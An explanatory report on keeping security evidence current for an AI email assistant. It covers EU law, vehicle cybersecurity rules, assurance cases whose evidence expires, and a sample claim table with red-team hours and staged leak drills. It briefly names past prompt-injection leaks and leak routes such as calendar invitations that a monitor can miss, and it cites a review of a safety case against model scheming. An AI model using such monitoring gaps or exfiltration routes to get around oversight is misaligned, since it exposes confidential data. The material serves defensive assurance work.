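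The Cyber Resilience Act defines the *support period* as the time during which a manufacturer must handle a product's vulnerabilities effectively (Springlex, *Annex VIII Conformity assessment procedures*). This period must last at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time (Article 13, Springlex 2024). The Act covers software products together with the remote processing they depend on, so it would probably cover an email assistant that comes with an app, but might not cover a purely online service.

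The Act guarantees repairs for five years, but it does not guarantee that the company can keep the same assistant. If a manufacturer releases a substantially changed version, Article 13(10) lets it repair only the newest one, provided that customers can move to it without paying for the new version or for changes to their own systems. The supplier could therefore meet its duty by replacing the model every six months, and each replacement would make earlier red-team results out of date.

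The duty to report is also limited, because it begins only when the manufacturer learns that somebody is exploiting a vulnerability. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers that used EchoLeak, so a similar case today would not trigger the 24-hour warning, however severe the flaw. A supplier whose logs cannot reveal an attack will have nothing to report.

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The first date in the table applies to sensitive uses such as recruitment, and the second to AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. An ordinary email assistant is not high-risk, but it could become so if the company used it to rank job applicants. The security requirements in Article 15 specifically mention data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a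 substantial modification, but changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider described them in the original assessment. Under Article 42, a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme counts as evidence of compliance with Article 15's security requirements as far as it covers them, so this evidence has the same limits as the certificate.

UN Regulation 155 requires separate assessments of the manufacturer and the product. An authority first examines how the manufacturer finds and handles security risks, and issues a certificate valid for at most three years. The manufacturer then needs approval for each type of vehicle. A car may stay on the road for fifteen years. The authority does not repeat its type approval every year, but regularly checks whether the manufacturer is still watching for attacks. A similar arrangement would suit AI assistants, because an assistant's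 model changes more often than its supplier does.

### Assurance cases whose evidence expires

Laws and certificates set general rules, but the company still needs an argument about its own assistant. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the supporting evidence and assumptions. The claim "The assistant sends nothing confidential to outsiders" might depend on two smaller claims, that a monitor checks every outgoing message and that the files carry the right labels. A proof, a test or an audit would support each one. If an auditor finds wrong labels, a reader can see which part of the argument fails.

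*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that assurance cases traditionally assume that the system and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage the changes. AI agents can break all three assumptions, since their models, prompts and tools change quickly and AI may produce the evidence. If the supplier's red team is an AI model, an update to that model changes the test. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls the result *evidence decay*, in which a claim made at release goes out of date even though the system has never failed a release test.

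*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme against its developers. It recommends that reviewers ask how long such a safety case stays valid and why, and that the case state what behaviour would void it. It also notes that the developer is working on abilities that could undermine the argument. A security case for the email assistant could likewise stop being valid, because the supplier keeps changing the model and attackers keep improving.

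Engineers of self-driving cars already connect monitoring to assurance cases. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), the standard UL 4600 requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show when a safety claim may no longer hold. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends timestamps on evidence and automatic links to earlier versions, so that a reviewer can see which version each test covered.

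The most detailed proposal is by Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*. Each piece of evidence gets a record of the exact configuration tested, a review date, an optional expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. When a component changes, the effect on the evidence depends on the size of the change and on how much the evidence relied on that component:

| Evidence depends on the component | Small patch | Minor change | Major change |
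|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

In Srivastava's scheme, a claim that loses its evidence becomes "unresolved", which does not count as safe. Permission to operate a system also cannot extend past the expiry date of any evidence it depends on. Srivastava presents the scheme as a specification not yet validated in practice, and its thresholds as examples for organisations to adjust.

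### A five-year case for the email assistant

Under that rule about expiry dates, no supplier could obtain a five-year permission on the basis of a red-team result that is good for six months. But it could make a claim that includes what happens when evidence runs out:

*At every moment of the five years, either all the evidence below is current, or the assistant has no outside connections and can only write drafts for employees to check and send.*

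The attacker in the threat model is still an outsider who can only send email. The figures in this table are examples that a company would adjust to its own risks.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Longest life | Ends early if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing labelled confidential leaves unless an employee approves the exact message | A proof about the monitor and a list of every way out | 12 months | The assistant gains a tool or a way out, or the monitor changes |
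| Confidential files carry the right label | A random check of 299 such files without an error | 3 months | Someone finds a wrong label, or the company adds a new file store |
| A leak takes an outsider at least 500 hours on average | 1,500 hours of failed attacks by skilled testers | 6 months | The model changes or attack ability jumps |
| The company notices a leak within 7 days | 29 staged leaks, all noticed in time | 3 months | The logs or the monitoring staff change |
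| The supplier repairs a serious flaw within 3 days of a report | Dated records of repairs and an unannounced drill | 6 months | The supplier misses a deadline |

The first row matters most, because a guarantee like CaMeL's does not weaken as attackers improve. In *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a paper from Google, Grzelak, Olive and Pande similarly recommend a layer of ordinary, predictable software around the model, because engineers can test that layer separately. The 12-month limit exists because someone has to check that the list of ways out is still complete.

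The numbers of trials in the second and fourth rows come from Srivastava. If 299 independent checks find no error, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its confidential files have the wrong label. If it catches all 29 staged leaks, it can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of similar leaks. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 0.1%, it would have to stage 2,995 leaks and catch them all.

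The attack-effort bound in the third row would not be enough on its own. At 100 hours of outside attack a year, it allows for one expected leak over the contract, and the flat-prior formula gives a 75% chance of no leaks. The testers are more useful as a check on the first row, so they should attack the complete system and look especially for a way out that the engineers forgot to list.

Suppose the supplier replaces the model. The red-team result becomes invalid because it depends on the old model, but the proof about the monitor still stands because it holds for any model. The supplier can avoid an interruption by testing the new model before the switch. Two replacements a year would require 3,000 hours of red-teaming annually, or about eight working years over the contract. This is affordable only if the supplier spreads the cost over many customers.

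A new tool has the opposite effect. If the supplier lets the assistant add events to outsiders' calendars, information can leave in the text of an invitation, a route the proof does not cover. The assistant must then go back to writing drafts until engineers have extended the proof, however well the model resists attack.

A jump in attackers' ability is harder to handle, because nothing in the assistant changes. Srivastava lists models, prompts, tools, permissions and memory among the components whose changes affect evidence, but not the attacker. The company should add the attacker to that list and define how large a jump would invalidate the evidence. For instance, the supplier could keep a copy of the first year's assistant with its outer safeguards switched off and run each important new attack tool against it. If a tool succeeded twice as often as the best earlier one, the red-team result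 would expire that day. The threshold should be agreed in advance, because otherwise the supplier could always argue that the latest jump was too small to matter.

Small changes can also add up. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules do not count accumulated patches and advises organisations to set their own limit. Under the EU scheme, a certification body can treat a collection of minor changes as a major one.

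An assurance case can cover only the dependencies that somebody has written down. A case that named only the list of trusted domains would not have revealed the Agentforce flaw, because the list stayed the same when one of its domains expired. Outside testers are valuable because they may notice an assumption that the supplier takes for granted.

### Whether good process means good security

Much of the evidence in such a case describes how people test, monitor and repair the system. Critics object that this diligence does not show that the system is secure. Janovsky and colleagues say the Common Criteria mainly assume that a correct development process will most likely produce a secure product, but their own figures on the number of vulnerabilities give this assumption little support. Srivastava concedes that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests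 behind it were poor. The email assistant could still leak a contract even if its supplier met every deadline in the table.

This objection is hard to answer for a system that is never updated. A maintained service is different because the process is part of what the supplier has promised. If the supplier claims that it will repair a flaw within three days, its repair record is direct evidence for that claim. Grzelak and colleagues therefore treat monitoring, response and repair as parts of security assurance.

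This reply works only if the evidence includes measured results. Srivastava distinguishes four levels of evidence for a safeguard: it merely exists, somebody has reviewed its design, somebody has measured its effect, or an independent party has verified its effect. A written policy on responding to leaks is at the lowest level, while twenty-nine staged leaks are near the top, or at the top if an outside firm ran them.

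Some statistical evidence also supports taking process seriously. In the study of certified products, stricter requirements for tracking a product's versions and components correlated with less severe vulnerabilities (−0.35), as did stricter vulnerability analysis (−0.34). Good record-keeping may help developers avoid serious mistakes, or careful developers may both keep good records and avoid such mistakes.

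Even if the company and the supplier meet every deadline in the table, a leak could continue for up to ten days. That may be acceptable to a company whose worst case is an embarrassing email, but a company negotiating a merger should not give the assistant access to the merger files.
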